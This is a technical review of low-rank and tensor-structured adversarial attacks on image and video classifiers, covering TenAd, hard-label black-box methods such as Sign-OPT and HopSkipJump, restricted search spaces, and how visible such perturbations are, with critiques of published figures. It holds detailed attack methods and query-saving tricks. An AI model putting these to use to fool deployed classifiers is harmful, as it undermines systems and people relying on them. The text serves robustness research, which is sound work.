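An attacker can write a perturbation as a low-rank tensor by treating rows, columns and colour channels as separate dimensions and building the array from a few patterns along each. This takes fewer numbers than limiting the rank of each channel separately, because the channels share their patterns. In *TenAd*, Haghjooei and Rezghi (2025) attacked video classifiers with rank-one tensors and report success after about 22 queries per video, although their timings suggest that the attack made thousands.

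### The CP and Tucker forms

A tensor is an array with any number of indices. A greyscale image has two, one for the row and one for the column. A colour image has a third index for the channel, and a video has a fourth for the frame.

Cho and colleagues used the CP and Tucker forms to clean images, but an attacker can also build a perturbation from them. In CP form, which extends the SVD's sum of modes to tensors, the perturbation of a colour image is

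δ(i, j, c) = a₁(i)b₁(j)w₁(c) + … + a_R(i)b_R(j)w_R(c).

Each term, called an outer product, multiplies a column pattern a, a row pattern b and a list w of three colour weights. The CP rank of δ is the smallest number of terms, R, that reproduces it exactly. A rank-one perturbation is a single pattern that appears in all three channels at different strengths. In a video, each term also has one weight per frame, so a rank-one perturbation is a still pattern whose strength changes over time.

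For a fixed channel c, the perturbation is a sum of R rank-one matrices, aᵣbᵣᵀ, with weights wᵣ(c). Each channel therefore has matrix rank at most R, and all three channels use the same R pairs of patterns. LoRa-PGD instead factorises each channel separately, so its channels need not share any patterns.

A perturbation's CP rank can be higher than the rank of any of its channels. Suppose the red channel has vertical stripes, the green channel horizontal stripes and the blue channel a checkerboard. Each channel has rank 1, but the perturbation has CP rank 3, because two terms cannot produce three linearly independent channels.

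The Tucker form lets any column pattern combine with any row pattern:

δ(i, j, c) = Σ S(p, q, s) A(i, p) B(j, q) W(c, s),

where the sum runs over p, q and s. The matrices A, B and W hold the column, row and colour patterns, and the small core array S gives the weight of each combination. The Tucker ranks count the independent patterns along each dimension. They are (2, 2, 3) for the stripes and checkerboard, which use only constant and alternating patterns along the rows and columns.

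The table shows how many numbers each form needs for a 224×224×3 image.

| Form | Calculation | Numbers | Share of full array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 100% |
| CP rank 1 | 224 + 224 + 3 | 451 | 0.3% |
| CP rank 10 | 10 × 451 | 4,510 | 3.0% |
| Tucker ranks (10, 10, 3) | 2,240 + 2,240 + 9 + 300 | 4,789 | 3.2% |
| Rank 10 in each channel | 3 × 10 × (224 + 224) | 13,440 | 8.9% |

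The last three forms limit each channel to rank 10. The channel-wise form needs about three times as many numbers as the other two because it allows 30 different column patterns and 30 different row patterns. The Tucker form can represent every perturbation of CP rank 10 and needs only 279 more numbers than the CP form.

Truncating a perturbation that has already been computed is harder in CP form than with matrices, because the Eckart–Young theorem has no equivalent for CP rank. A best approximation of a given CP rank may not exist. For the Tucker form, an attacker can apply an SVD along each dimension in turn and discard the weaker patterns. With three dimensions, the error is at most √3 times the smallest possible.

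### The cost of sharing patterns

Sharing patterns between channels can weaken an attack. With an ℓ2 budget τ and a gradient G, the best CP rank-one step raises the loss by about τ times the largest value of

Σ G(i, j, c) a(i) b(j) w(c)

over all a, b and w of length 1, compared with τ‖G‖₂ for an unrestricted step. If the entries of G are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, this value is on average at most √224 + √224 + √3, or about 32, while ‖G‖₂ is about 388. The rank-one step then keeps at most 8% of the gain, compared with 13% if each channel has its own rank-one pattern.

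For a video of sixteen 112×112 frames, the same calculation gives at most 3.5%, so a rank-one perturbation would need at least 29 times the ℓ2 norm of an unrestricted one. Real gradients are probably much more concentrated than noise, but Haghjooei and Rezghi did not measure how concentrated they are.

### Distance to the boundary

TenAd needs only the predicted class. Without scores, an attacker can't tell whether a small change has helped, because the label usually stays the same. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, solved this problem for still images by searching over directions. For a direction θ, they define

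g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y,

where f returns the predicted class. This is the distance from the image to the decision boundary along θ. It usually changes smoothly with θ, so the attacker can minimise it step by step.

To compute g for the first direction, the attacker moves outwards in equal steps until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the last step to locate the boundary. Each later direction differs only slightly from the previous one, so the search starts at the previous distance and moves in or out by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two points. It then halves that interval as before.

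The attacker estimates the slope of g from a random Gaussian direction u:

slope estimate = u · (g(θ + βu) − g(θ))/β.

Cheng and colleagues set β to 0.005 and averaged 20 such estimates per step, because a single estimate is very noisy in high dimensions. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, their attack reached a mean ℓ2 norm of 6.98 after about 71,000 queries and 3.11 after about 237,000. The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack reached 1.94.

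Most of these queries go into computing g, which takes tens of queries each time, according to *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019). Its faster method makes one query in the new direction at the old distance. If the model misclassifies that image, the new direction has a shorter path to the boundary. The query gives only the sign of the change in g, but the method reduced the number of queries by a factor of 5 to 10.

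### How TenAd updates its patterns

Haghjooei and Rezghi attacked C3D, a convolutional network that classifies 16-frame clips. Each clip has 112×112×3×16 = 602,112 values. TenAd restricts the perturbation to one outer product,

δ = λ · θ₁ ∘ θ₂ ∘ θ₃ ∘ θ₄,

where ∘ denotes the outer product and the four patterns, for rows, columns, colours and frames, are scaled to length 1. They hold 112 + 112 + 3 + 16 = 243 numbers, and λ is the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. Haghjooei and Rezghi say that one such term was enough in practice.

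Each round has three steps:

1. Compute g for the current four patterns.
2. For each pattern in turn, add a small random vector βu to that pattern alone and compute g again. The change in g, divided by β and multiplied by u, estimates the slope for that pattern.
3. Move each pattern against its estimated slope.

If the estimates are uninformative, the attacker divides β by ten. The starting patterns can come from a CP or Tucker decomposition of the clean video. The leading Tucker patterns tend to be broad and smooth, while later ones contain finer detail.

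Having few parameters should help because random slope estimates get noisier with more dimensions. Cheng and colleagues prove that, if g is smooth, the number of rounds has an upper bound proportional to the number of dimensions. Going from 602,112 dimensions to 243 divides the dimension factor in that bound by about 2,500, although the smoothness of g may also change.

Haghjooei and Rezghi describe another version that adds random noise to the whole tensor and uses the chain rule to obtain all four slopes. It computes g twice per round instead of five times, but it probably loses much of the advantage. Most of the noise lies in directions that no small change to the four patterns can reproduce. That noise still changes g, which makes the slope estimates less reliable.

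### Results on video

Haghjooei and Rezghi used clips from two collections of human actions, UCF-101 (13,320 videos, 101 classes) and HMDB-51 (about 7,000 videos, 51 classes). They compared TenAd with three other attacks:

- **Heuristic**, from *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019), changes only the most important frames and the regions that stand out in them.
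- **SVA**, from *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), trains an agent to choose the frames.
- **VBAD**, from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019), transfers a tentative perturbation to the target and corrects it block by block.

In each cell of the table, the UCF-101 result comes first and the HMDB-51 result second. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and patterns, and equals 1 for identical images.

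| Attack | Videos fooled (%) | Mean queries | Mean absolute perturbation | SSIM | Time relative to TenAd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TenAd | 98.1 / 99.2 | 22.5 / 22.4 | 68.6 / 73.4 | 0.42 / 0.39 | 1 / 1 |
| Heuristic | 97.5 / 99.2 | 53,596 / 5,948 | 96.2 / 94.3 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 8.1 / 1.7 |
| SVA | 86.9 / 96.3 | 4,474 / 3,329 | 53.2 / 56.8 | <0.001 / <0.001 | 1.0 / 0.7 |
| VBAD | 87.0 / 95.0 | 71,481 / 68,584 | 56.5 / 59.6 | <0.001 / <0.001 | 4.6 / 4.9 |

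TenAd fooled the network at least as often as the other attacks and had the highest SSIM. The fooling rate is hard to interpret on its own because TenAd's published formula sets no upper limit on λ. The query counts, perturbation sizes and SSIM values also have problems.

### How many queries did TenAd make?

The figure of 22 queries is too low for the method as described, because a single round computes g five times and each computation takes tens of queries.

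The running times support the same conclusion. On HMDB-51, TenAd took 60% as long as the Heuristic attack but supposedly made only 0.4% as many queries. Both attacks compute g by repeatedly querying the same network, so one query should take about as long in either. At the Heuristic attack's speed, TenAd would have had time for about 3,600 queries per video on HMDB-51 and 6,600 on UCF-101.

These estimates are rough, because TenAd may also take time to decompose the video to find its starting patterns. But they would fit if the published figure counts rounds, since 22 rounds with five computations of g each, at 30 to 60 queries per computation, give about the same totals. TenAd would then still need fewer queries than the Heuristic attack and VBAD, but slightly more than SVA.

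### Perturbation size and similarity

Haghjooei and Rezghi define the mean absolute perturbation as an average over every pixel value in the video. They also report a version that averages only over the frames and regions the attack changed. TenAd and VBAD change every frame, so the two versions should be equal. Instead, the first is 16 times the second, which suggests that they computed the first by summing over the 16 frames instead of averaging.

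Dividing by 16 gives more plausible sizes on the 0–255 scale. After this division, TenAd's average change per value is 4.3 on UCF-101 and 4.6 on HMDB-51, compared with 3.3 and 3.6 for SVA, 3.5 and 3.7 for VBAD, and 6.0 and 5.9 for the Heuristic attack.

The best available baseline is the attack by Cheng and colleagues, which minimises the same function g without a rank limit. Haghjooei and Rezghi did not test it, but *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* reports results for it on C3D. On UCF-101, the attack needed a median of about 18,000 queries, and its average change per value was 4.25, almost the same as TenAd's. If TenAd made about 6,600 queries, the rank-one form may have reduced the number of queries by more than half for perturbations of similar size. On HMDB-51, the unrestricted attack needed about 14,500 queries, but its average change was only 2.9,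 so TenAd's perturbations were about 60% larger.

That comparison combines results from different papers, and such results can differ widely even for the same attack. *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning* reports about 24,900 queries for SVA on HMDB-51, more than seven times the number in the TenAd comparison. The original paper on the Heuristic attack reports a median of about 12,900 queries on UCF-101, a quarter of the mean that Haghjooei and Rezghi report. The Heuristic attack also had more information than TenAd, because its attacker sees the probability of the top class.

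The SSIM values cannot all be averages over frames, as they are defined to be. For SVA on UCF-101, Haghjooei and Rezghi report an SSIM of 0.00012 and list 263,424 parameters, the number of values in seven frames. The other nine of the 16 frames are unchanged and have an SSIM of 1, so the average should be at least 9/16, or 0.56, unless the changed frames score below zero.

Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) write in *VCR-Bench* that such results are hard to reproduce because implementations are scattered and incompatible. Their benchmark runs 14 attacks on video classifiers under one protocol but does not include TenAd. Average SSIM for each classifier ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, compared with 0.39 to 0.42 for TenAd, which was tested on a different dataset.

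### What carries over to still images

TenAd's method applies to a colour image if the attacker drops the frame pattern. Each round then computes g four times, and the search covers 451 numbers instead of 150,528. This 334-fold reduction is much smaller than the one for video. Most of the reduction comes from combining row and column patterns, which channel-wise factors also do. A separate rank-one pattern in each channel needs 1,344 numbers, so the CP form reduces the count only by a further factor of three.

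No published attack on still images appears to limit the whole perturbation to a low CP or Tucker rank. It is therefore unknown how many terms such an attack would need at the usual budgets, or how well it would work against adversarially trained networks.

The closest evidence comes from attacks that happen to use few patterns. Tsuzuku and Sato fooled ImageNet networks with single Fourier waves, which have a CP rank of at most two if the channels contain multiples of the same wave. The nuclear-norm attack of Kazemi and colleagues needs little more than one mode per channel at small budgets, but each channel can use a different mode.

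Some label-only attacks on images also start from a rank-one tensor. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two, RayS and ADBA, that begin by changing every value by the same amount. Both then flip the signs of smaller and smaller blocks, so the perturbation need not stay low-rank.

A simple white-box test could modify LoRa-PGD to use one pair of matrices U and V for all three channels, with three colour weights per mode. Comparing this version with the original at the same ℓ2 norm and rank would show how much sharing patterns across channels weakens the attack.

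### Tensors that organise the search

A tensor can also guide an attack without limiting the rank of the perturbation. *Tensor Train Decomposition for Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2023) introduces a black-box attack of this kind and tests it on seven ImageNet classifiers, with up to 10,000 queries per image. The attacker uses a second model with accessible gradients to identify the pixels that matter most, then searches for the best combination of changes to them.

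The search uses a tensor with one index per pixel. Each entry describes how promising one combination of pixel changes is. With 1,000 pixels and three options for each (raise, lower or leave alone), there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to store. A tensor train, the chain of small arrays that Entezari used to clean images, can approximate this tensor with about 75,000 numbers if each link has size 5. The attacker samples combinations from the tensor train, queries the model with them and makes the most successful ones more likely in the next round.

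Low rank here describes how the choices for different pixels depend on one another. It does not limit the matrix rank of the colour channels, and changes to scattered pixels usually have high matrix rank.

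## Do restricted search spaces help an attacker who can only query the model?

A restricted search space helps a black-box attacker if it contains more of the model's gradient than a random space of the same size. In published tests, attackers using such spaces found smaller perturbations with the same number of queries. Spaces of smooth patterns provide much of this benefit, and no experiment has shown that low matrix rank causes it.

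### What a query reveals

The gradient for an ImageNet image has 150,528 components, but a query that only shows whether the model was fooled provides at most one bit. The attacker must therefore combine many queries to estimate a single direction.

HopSkipJump, a label-only attack from 2019, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original image. Each round has three steps:

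1. At a point on the decision boundary, add B small random directions u₁, …, u_B one at a time. Record φ = +1 if the model is still fooled and φ = −1 if it is not.
2. Average the products φu to estimate the gradient, and step along this estimate.
3. Move back towards the original image until the boundary is reached again.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, calculated how accurate this estimate is when the directions come from a subspace with n dimensions. Let ρ be the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace, divided by the gradient's full length. For very small, mutually perpendicular steps, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is

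c · ρ · √(B/n),

where c is about 0.8 in high dimensions. Each random direction overlaps with the gradient by about 0.8ρ/√n on average. The recorded sign makes these overlaps add up, while the sum of B perpendicular unit vectors has length √B.

With 100 queries in the full space, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.02, so they are almost perpendicular. Li and colleagues found that a subspace with one sixteenth of the dimensions could reach ρ = 0.5. The formula then gives a cosine of about 0.04, although they state 0.06. Because the cosine grows with the square root of the number of queries, B, doubling it in the full space would take four times as many queries.

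A random subspace gives no such benefit. Its ρ is about √(n/d), where d is the full number of dimensions, so n cancels out and the cosine is the same as in the full space. A subspace improves the estimate only if it holds more than its proportional share of the gradient's squared length. The subspace with ρ = 0.5 holds 25% of that squared length in 6.25% of the dimensions.

Score-based attacks also slow down as the number of dimensions grows. *AutoZOOM* (2018) cites an error bound for convex losses proportional to √(d/T) after T rounds in d dimensions, so ten times as many dimensions require ten times as many rounds for the same bound. TenAd, the rank-one video attack, reduces the number of search parameters for the same reason.

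The restriction also has a drawback, because for a linear model it makes the smallest successful perturbation 1/ρ times as large. A restricted attack may therefore do better than an unrestricted one at first, but do worse once the unrestricted attack has had enough queries.

### Smooth search spaces

Li and colleagues added three 9,408-dimensional subspaces to HopSkipJump. The first contains random 56×56 colour images enlarged to 224×224 by interpolation, and the second contains only low-frequency cosine waves. For the third, they computed gradients on 280,000 ImageNet images, averaged them over five reference models, and used principal component analysis (PCA) to extract the strongest shared directions.

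They attacked a ResNet-18 on 50 pairs of ImageNet images, trying to make one image look like the other while keeping its original label. The table shows the percentage of pairs whose perturbation fell below a given size. The ℓ2 limits are converted from their reported mean squared errors.

| Queries | ℓ2 limit | Full space | Enlarged images | Low frequencies | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12.3 | 16 | 40 | 42 | 36 |
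| 10,000 | 12.3 | 50 | 74 | 76 | 74 |
| 20,000 | 12.3 | 84 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| 20,000 | 3.9 | 28 | 70 | 66 | 68 |

All three subspaces clearly beat the full space. They differ from one another by at most three image pairs, so the test does not show which is best. Enlarging small random images requires no reference model or training data, yet it worked about as well as PCA on 280,000 gradients. Li and colleagues suggest that even this many gradients may be too few for PCA in such a large space.

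### Searching through an autoencoder

Liu and colleagues, whose argument for low rank was discussed earlier, also learn their search space from the gradients of a reference model. The attacker needs such a model and some images, but neither has to match the target. Most tests used a DenseNet-121 as the reference model and 9,000 ImageNet images.

The attacker first computes the reference model's gradient for each image and multiplies it by a map of the pixels that matter most to the prediction. A convolutional autoencoder then learns to compress and rebuild both the original and the weighted gradients. Its encoder reduces each gradient to a smaller code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image-sized array. The attack needs only the decoder. The attacker draws random codes, decodes them, and uses the results in place of an existing attack's random directions.

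Earlier attacks used similar components. According to Li and colleagues, *AutoZOOM* searches through a decoder trained on natural images. *Subspace Attack* (2019) guides its search with gradients from reference models. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes NonLinear-BA, which estimates gradients through an autoencoder or another generative network. When the gradients had complex patterns, one version of NonLinear-BA stopped improving after relatively few queries, which would be consistent with its search space leaving out too much of the gradient.

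Liu and colleagues tested their method on 100 correctly classified images per dataset and model, plus another 1,000 ImageNet images for the vision transformer. The table shows the median ℓ2 norm of the perturbations before and after they restricted the search spaces of three label-only attacks. The pixel maps come from GradCAM, one of four explanation methods that gave similar results.

| Target | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT | RamBoAttack | HopSkipJump, targeted |
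|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 1.63 → 1.07 | 5.57 → 1.71 | 1.88 → 1.10 | 4.14 → 2.78 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 2.05 → 1.40 | 5.32 → 2.46 | 2.05 → 1.32 | 6.50 → 5.84 |
| CUB-200 birds, ResNet-50 | 2.64 → 0.82 | 3.05 → 0.55 | 2.53 → 1.04 | 9.14 → 3.64 |
| Stanford Cars, ResNet-34 | 2.94 → 2.51 | 3.09 → 2.23 | 2.73 → 1.79 | 9.62 → 6.63 |

Restricting the search space helped the attacker in every case. With HopSkipJump and an ℓ2 budget of 2, the restriction lowered the vision transformer's accuracy from 39% to 20%. On the bird classifier, plain HopSkipJump needed about 10,000 queries to reduce accuracy to 66%, while the restricted version needed fewer than 1,000.

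Some of the largest gains came from attacks that performed poorly without the restriction. On the vision transformer, plain Sign-OPT needed more than three times the perturbation norm of plain HopSkipJump, and the restriction only brought it down to about plain HopSkipJump's level. For Bandits, a score-based attack limited to 10,000 queries, the median norm fell from 11.18 to about 2.7 on CUB-200 and from 10.55 to about 4.0 on ImageNet. The restricted version still did worse on ImageNet than plain HopSkipJump, although Bandits uses the model's scores.

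Liu and colleagues ran each attack until it approached convergence. But, as with LoRa-PGD, a perfect unrestricted search would never do worse than a perfect restricted one. The results therefore show that the restricted search was more efficient, but not that the smallest adversarial perturbations lie in the restricted space.

### Defended models

Liu and colleagues also attacked four defended networks with HopSkipJump. On a ResNet-50 that they trained on CUB-200 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, the median norm fell from 2.95 to about 0.9. On a network protected by defensive distillation, it fell from 2.65 to between 1.02 and 1.16.

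These two defences provided little protection in the first place. The undefended bird classifier had median norms of 2.64 and 0.82, so TRADES raised the norm required by the restricted attack by less than 0.1. Liu and colleagues trained the TRADES network against perturbations of size 5, so its low median suggests that the training did not work as intended or that the two sizes are on different scales.

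The two ImageNet networks, which other researchers had trained against ℓ∞ attacks, are a better test. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, restricting the search space lowered accuracy from 58% to about 47% on one network and from 76% to between 57% and 60% on the other. The restriction therefore helps the attacker against adversarially trained models too, but less than the TRADES result suggests.

### Does matrix rank do the work?

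Liu and colleagues call their search space low-rank, but their method limits the size of the code, not the matrix rank of the decoded perturbation. For example, a decoder could turn a single nonzero number into a multiple of the identity matrix, which has full rank. They do not report the singular values of the perturbations their attack finds.

The search space need not be a linear subspace either. The decoder uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. A small ReLU decoder could turn the code t into the pair (max(t, 0), max(−t, 0)). The codes 1 and −1 then give (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a one-number code can produce directions that span two dimensions. HopSkipJump adds up many decoded directions, and the sum can lie in a space with many more dimensions than the code has.

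The smooth spaces of Li and colleagues limit matrix rank. Every channel in them has the form AQBᵀ, where Q is a 56×56 matrix and A and B hold fixed column and row patterns, so its rank is at most 56 out of 224. The rank limit alone does not explain the benefit, which depends on the choice of patterns. If A and B held random perpendicular patterns instead of smooth ones, the rank limit and the number of dimensions would be the same, but the space would contain on average only (56/224)² = 1/16 of the gradient's squared length, even for a gradient of rank one. This is the same share as for any random subspace of that size.

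Smoothness could also explain part of the autoencoder's success. Against a bird classifier, the median norm was 1.81 for the plain attack, about 0.76 in a space learned from photographs of faces, and about 0.6 in a space learned from ImageNet images. Liu and colleagues suggest that the face images helped because models trained on natural images learn similar low-level features. If so, a generic space of smooth patterns might capture much of the same information. They did not compare their method with a low-frequency or random subspace.

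Their only comparison with a linear subspace used PCA, which did about as well as the unrestricted attack. They conclude that gradients have a nonlinear structure that only the autoencoder captures. But they extracted 9,024 components from the gradients of about 9,000 images, so PCA discarded almost none of the directions those gradients span, and random sampling gave weak directions as much weight as strong ones. Li and colleagues kept a similar number of components from 280,000 gradients, and their PCA space worked well.

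The differences between datasets do not clearly support a rank explanation either. Liu and colleagues attribute the large gains on CUB-200 to the lower rank they inferred for attacks on its specialised bird classifier. A car classifier is similarly specialised, yet HopSkipJump gained less on Stanford Cars than on any other dataset in the untargeted tests. The architectures also differ, so the comparison is inconclusive.

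A direct test would run the same attack with the autoencoder, a low-frequency space and a random space of equal dimension, and measure ρ and the singular values of the resulting perturbations.

### LSDAT and the sparse part of an image

Esmaeili, Edraki and colleagues (2021), in *LSDAT*, use low rank differently. They split an image X into a low-rank part L, which mostly holds the background, and a sparse part S, which holds edges and other details. The split minimises

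‖L‖_* + λ‖S‖₁, subject to X = L + S,

where ‖L‖_* is the nuclear norm, ‖S‖₁ is the sum of absolute pixel values, and λ sets the balance between them.

The attacker applies the same split to an image from another class. LSDAT then leaves the original's low-rank part unchanged and gradually replaces its sparse part with the other image's. At each step, it projects the change onto the allowed budget and queries the model. If the label does not change after a set number of steps, the attacker tries another starting image, up to 100 in total. The perturbation follows the difference between two sparse parts, so it need not have low rank.

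LSDAT is designed to use very few queries and never estimates a gradient. Against a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, LSDAT fooled the model on 47.6% of images with an ℓ2 budget of 10, using an average of 42 queries per success. HopSkipJump fooled the model on 14.8%, with an average of 887 queries. With a budget of 20, LSDAT fooled the model on 25.8% of images with a single query, but a perturbation of that size changes a typical pixel value by about 13 levels on the 0–255 scale.

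Liu and colleagues compared their restricted HopSkipJump with the attack of Esmaeili and colleagues on an EfficientNet and 100 ImageNet images. The median ℓ2 norm of the perturbations was 1.40 for the restricted HopSkipJump and 16.33 for the other attack. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence for searching a low-rank space of perturbations instead of using the low-rank structure of images.

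HopSkipJump without a restricted space already had a median of 2.05 on the same model, which accounts for about 96% of the gap. It keeps refining its perturbation over thousands of queries, while LSDAT stops at the first success. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that LSDAT may do well with very few queries. In their setup, HopSkipJump tests 100 random directions before its first step, more than twice the average number of queries LSDAT used at a budget of 10.

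### When a small subspace contains an attack

The theory of low-dimensional attacks asks whether a successful perturbation exists in a subspace, regardless of how many queries an attacker needs to find it. Dohmatob and colleagues answer this for two-class models. Let f(x) be the model's score, positive for one class, and define the margin of an image as

m(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖.

For a linear model, this is the distance to the decision boundary. A subspace V is called (α, δ)-viable if, for all but a fraction δ of the images, at least a share α of the gradient's length lies inside V.

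Their main theorem also assumes that the gradient has length at least β for all but a fraction γ of the images, and that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. For an ℓ2 budget ε no larger than αβ/L, the share of images that can be fooled within V is then at least

P(m(x) ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ.

If V is random, the bound applies to the average over V. The proof uses a step of length ε along the gradient's projection, which lowers the score by at least αε‖∇f(x)‖ to first order. Curvature can cancel at most Lε²/2, which is no more than half of this decrease when ε ≤ αβ/L. The remaining half is enough to cross the boundary if the margin is at most αε/2.

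Dohmatob and colleagues analyze a linear model, which needs no allowance for curvature, with Gaussian data in d dimensions and a boundary through the origin. They show that an attacker restricted to a random subspace of √d dimensions can fool the model on about 68% of images with a budget of d^(1/4). At ImageNet's size, the subspace has 388 dimensions and the budget is about 20, or 5% of the norm of a typical data point. An unrestricted attacker achieves the same success rate with a budget of 1, so the random subspace still contains attacks, but they are about 20 times as large.

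If the gradient changes by at most θ within the budget, a second theorem replaces αε/2 with (α − θ/β)ε. For α = 0.5 and θ/β = 0.1, the attacker can reach images with margins up to 0.4ε. The 2022 version gives a different constant in this theorem, which would imply that every viable subspace is as good as the full space for a linear model. The 2023 version corrects the constant.

The proofs cover networks with random hidden weights and two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training, but not fully trained deep networks. In experiments that included a trained network distinguishing handwritten zeros from eights, the measured fooling rates stayed above the predicted minimum.

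The 2022 version also includes a theorem that if images of one class evenly fill a ball of radius 1, moving them all by ε in any single direction takes at least 1 − exp(−ε²d/8) of them outside it. For d = 150,528 and ε = 0.01, this lower bound is about 85%. Real classifiers are much less sensitive to random directions, as the earlier tests of universal perturbations showed, so photographs do not fit the assumption that images evenly fill a ball.

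### How success depends on dimension

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured the cost of a random restriction. They ran 16-step PGD on a ResNet-50 and 10,000 ImageNet images, and let it change only a random subset of pixel values. For an ℓp budget ε with p > 1, the success rate depended almost entirely on

ε · (k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

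k is the number of values the attack may change. The factor is √(k/d) for an ℓ2 budget, which matches the result for random subspaces above, and k/d for an ℓ∞ budget. Smaller networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern.

A linear model explains the formula. With an ℓ∞ budget, changing each allowed value by ε raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries at those values. A random 1% of the values contributes about 1% of the total, so the attacker needs 100 times the budget. With an ℓ2 budget, the same restriction keeps about 1% of the gradient's squared length, or 10% of its length, so the attacker needs only ten times the budget.

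Godfrey and colleagues report that success fell markedly only when the attack could change fewer than about 10% of the values. The formula has no threshold at 10%, so this figure depends on the budgets they tested. Such perturbations can still have full matrix rank. A random 10% of a 224×224 channel gives about 22 changeable values per row, which is almost certainly enough for rank 224.

The experiments cover only random subspaces, but according to the paper, a carefully chosen one can do better. For a nearly linear model and an ℓ2 budget, a subspace that holds a share ρ² of the gradient's squared length works about as well as a random subspace with ρ²d dimensions. The 9,408-dimensional space with ρ = 0.5 would then allow perturbations as small as those in a random space of about 37,600 dimensions, while the attacker would search only 9,408.

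## Does concentrating the norm in few singular modes make an attack easier to see?

The available evidence does not show whether concentrating an attack's norm in few singular modes makes it easier to see. Researchers who report that low-rank attacks are invisible based this on inspecting example images themselves and, in one case, also on a similarity score. Studies with human observers show that changes of equal norm can differ greatly in visibility, partly because of where they are in the picture, which singular values do not indicate.

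### Judgements by eye

Savostianova and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD and with LoRa-PGD at 10% and 50% of full rank, all against the Wang2023 network. With the ℓ2 norm fixed at 0.5, they judged the attacks equally imperceptible. They concluded that concentrating the norm in a few modes "does not increase the perceivability of the attack to human observers", but they did not recruit observers or compute a similarity score.

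Their figure also includes LoRa-PGD attacks with the same nuclear norm as PGD. Matching the ℓ2 norm ensures that any difference in visibility comes from the structure of the pattern, but matching the nuclear norm also makes the low-rank attack larger, with an ℓ2 norm at least twice PGD's at rank 3. Savostianova and colleagues describe the attacks as similarly imperceptible at all ranks, apparently including these larger ones. If they could not see a doubling in size, their inspection was too coarse to reveal a moderate effect of rank.

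They showed no ImageNet examples, and at their budget the perturbations would have been barely visible. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.25, spread evenly over 150,528 values, changes each value by 0.16 levels on the 0–255 scale, and rounding to whole levels would erase most of it.

Kazemi and colleagues also judged visibility by eye. On CIFAR-10, all their perturbed images at nuclear radius 1 looked identical to the originals, and on ImageNet they put the limit of invisibility at radius 10. Larger radii produced visible blurring. Image size accounts for most of the difference between the two limits, although they attribute it to ImageNet's greater complexity. A rank-one N×N channel with nuclear norm ρ has a root-mean-square change of ρ/N, which on the 0–255 scale is 8 levels for CIFAR-10 at radius 1 and 11 levels for ImageNet at radius 10.

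One of the paper's strongest CIFAR-10 attacks cut an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to 3% accuracy, but it used radius 3, three times the radius the paper describes as invisible. The ImageNet attacks used radii of 1 to 5, all below the paper's limit for that dataset.

Kazemi and colleagues add that a visible change may still go unsuspected if people take it for ordinary blur. Going unsuspected is a weaker requirement than being invisible. To test for it, one would ask observers whether someone had tampered with the image. They might say no even when they can tell the image from the original.

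### Adding 256 to every pixel

Haghjooei and Rezghi, who developed the video attack TenAd, argue that a rank-one change can be very large and still invisible. They added a video-sized array, with every entry equal to 256, to clean frames. The classifier then made mistakes, although the frames they display look almost unchanged.

The sum cannot look like that on a 0–255 scale, because every value becomes 256 or more and clipping to the valid range turns every frame white. Haghjooei and Rezghi mention neither clipping nor rescaling, but two common ways of handling images would hide the shift. Some software rescales each image so that its darkest value becomes black and its brightest becomes white, which removes any uniform shift. Unsigned 8-bit integers wrap around after 255, so adding 256 returns the original number.

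The display step probably removed the perturbation, while the classifier received values far outside the valid range. If so, the viewer saw a different image from the one the classifier received, and the example is not evidence of how visible a rank-one pattern is.

### Identical singular values, different appearance

Rank alone does not determine visibility, because patterns with the same singular values can look very different. The table compares four changes to a 32×32 colour image, each with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5.

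| Pattern | Values changed | Change per value (0–255 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift of the whole image | 3,072 | 2.3 |
| Stripe one column wide, all three channels | 96 | 13 |
| One pixel, all three channels | 3 | 74 |
| One value in one channel | 1 | 128 |

Every channel that changes has rank one. In the first three patterns, each channel has one nonzero singular value, 0.289, so no formula based on singular values can tell them apart. The singular values also stay the same if the attacker moves the stripe from a patch of grass to a clear sky, or shuffles the rows and columns of a smooth pattern until it looks like noise.

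No entry of a matrix can exceed the largest singular value in magnitude. If a channel has Frobenius norm F spread equally over r modes, its largest singular value is F/√r, so no pixel value can change by more than that. At the norm in the table, 32 equal modes limit every change to 13 levels, while a single mode allows up to 74. Concentrating the norm therefore makes conspicuous spots possible but not inevitable, as the uniform shift shows.

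A low-rank pattern may also be harder to hide in texture. Kazemi and colleagues note that people have more trouble seeing changes in regions where pixel values vary a lot. Suppose a photograph has foliage in its top-left and bottom-right quarters and smooth walls in the other two. A rank-one perturbation is a column pattern times a row pattern, so its root-mean-square strengths in the four quarters satisfy

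top left × bottom right = top right × bottom left.

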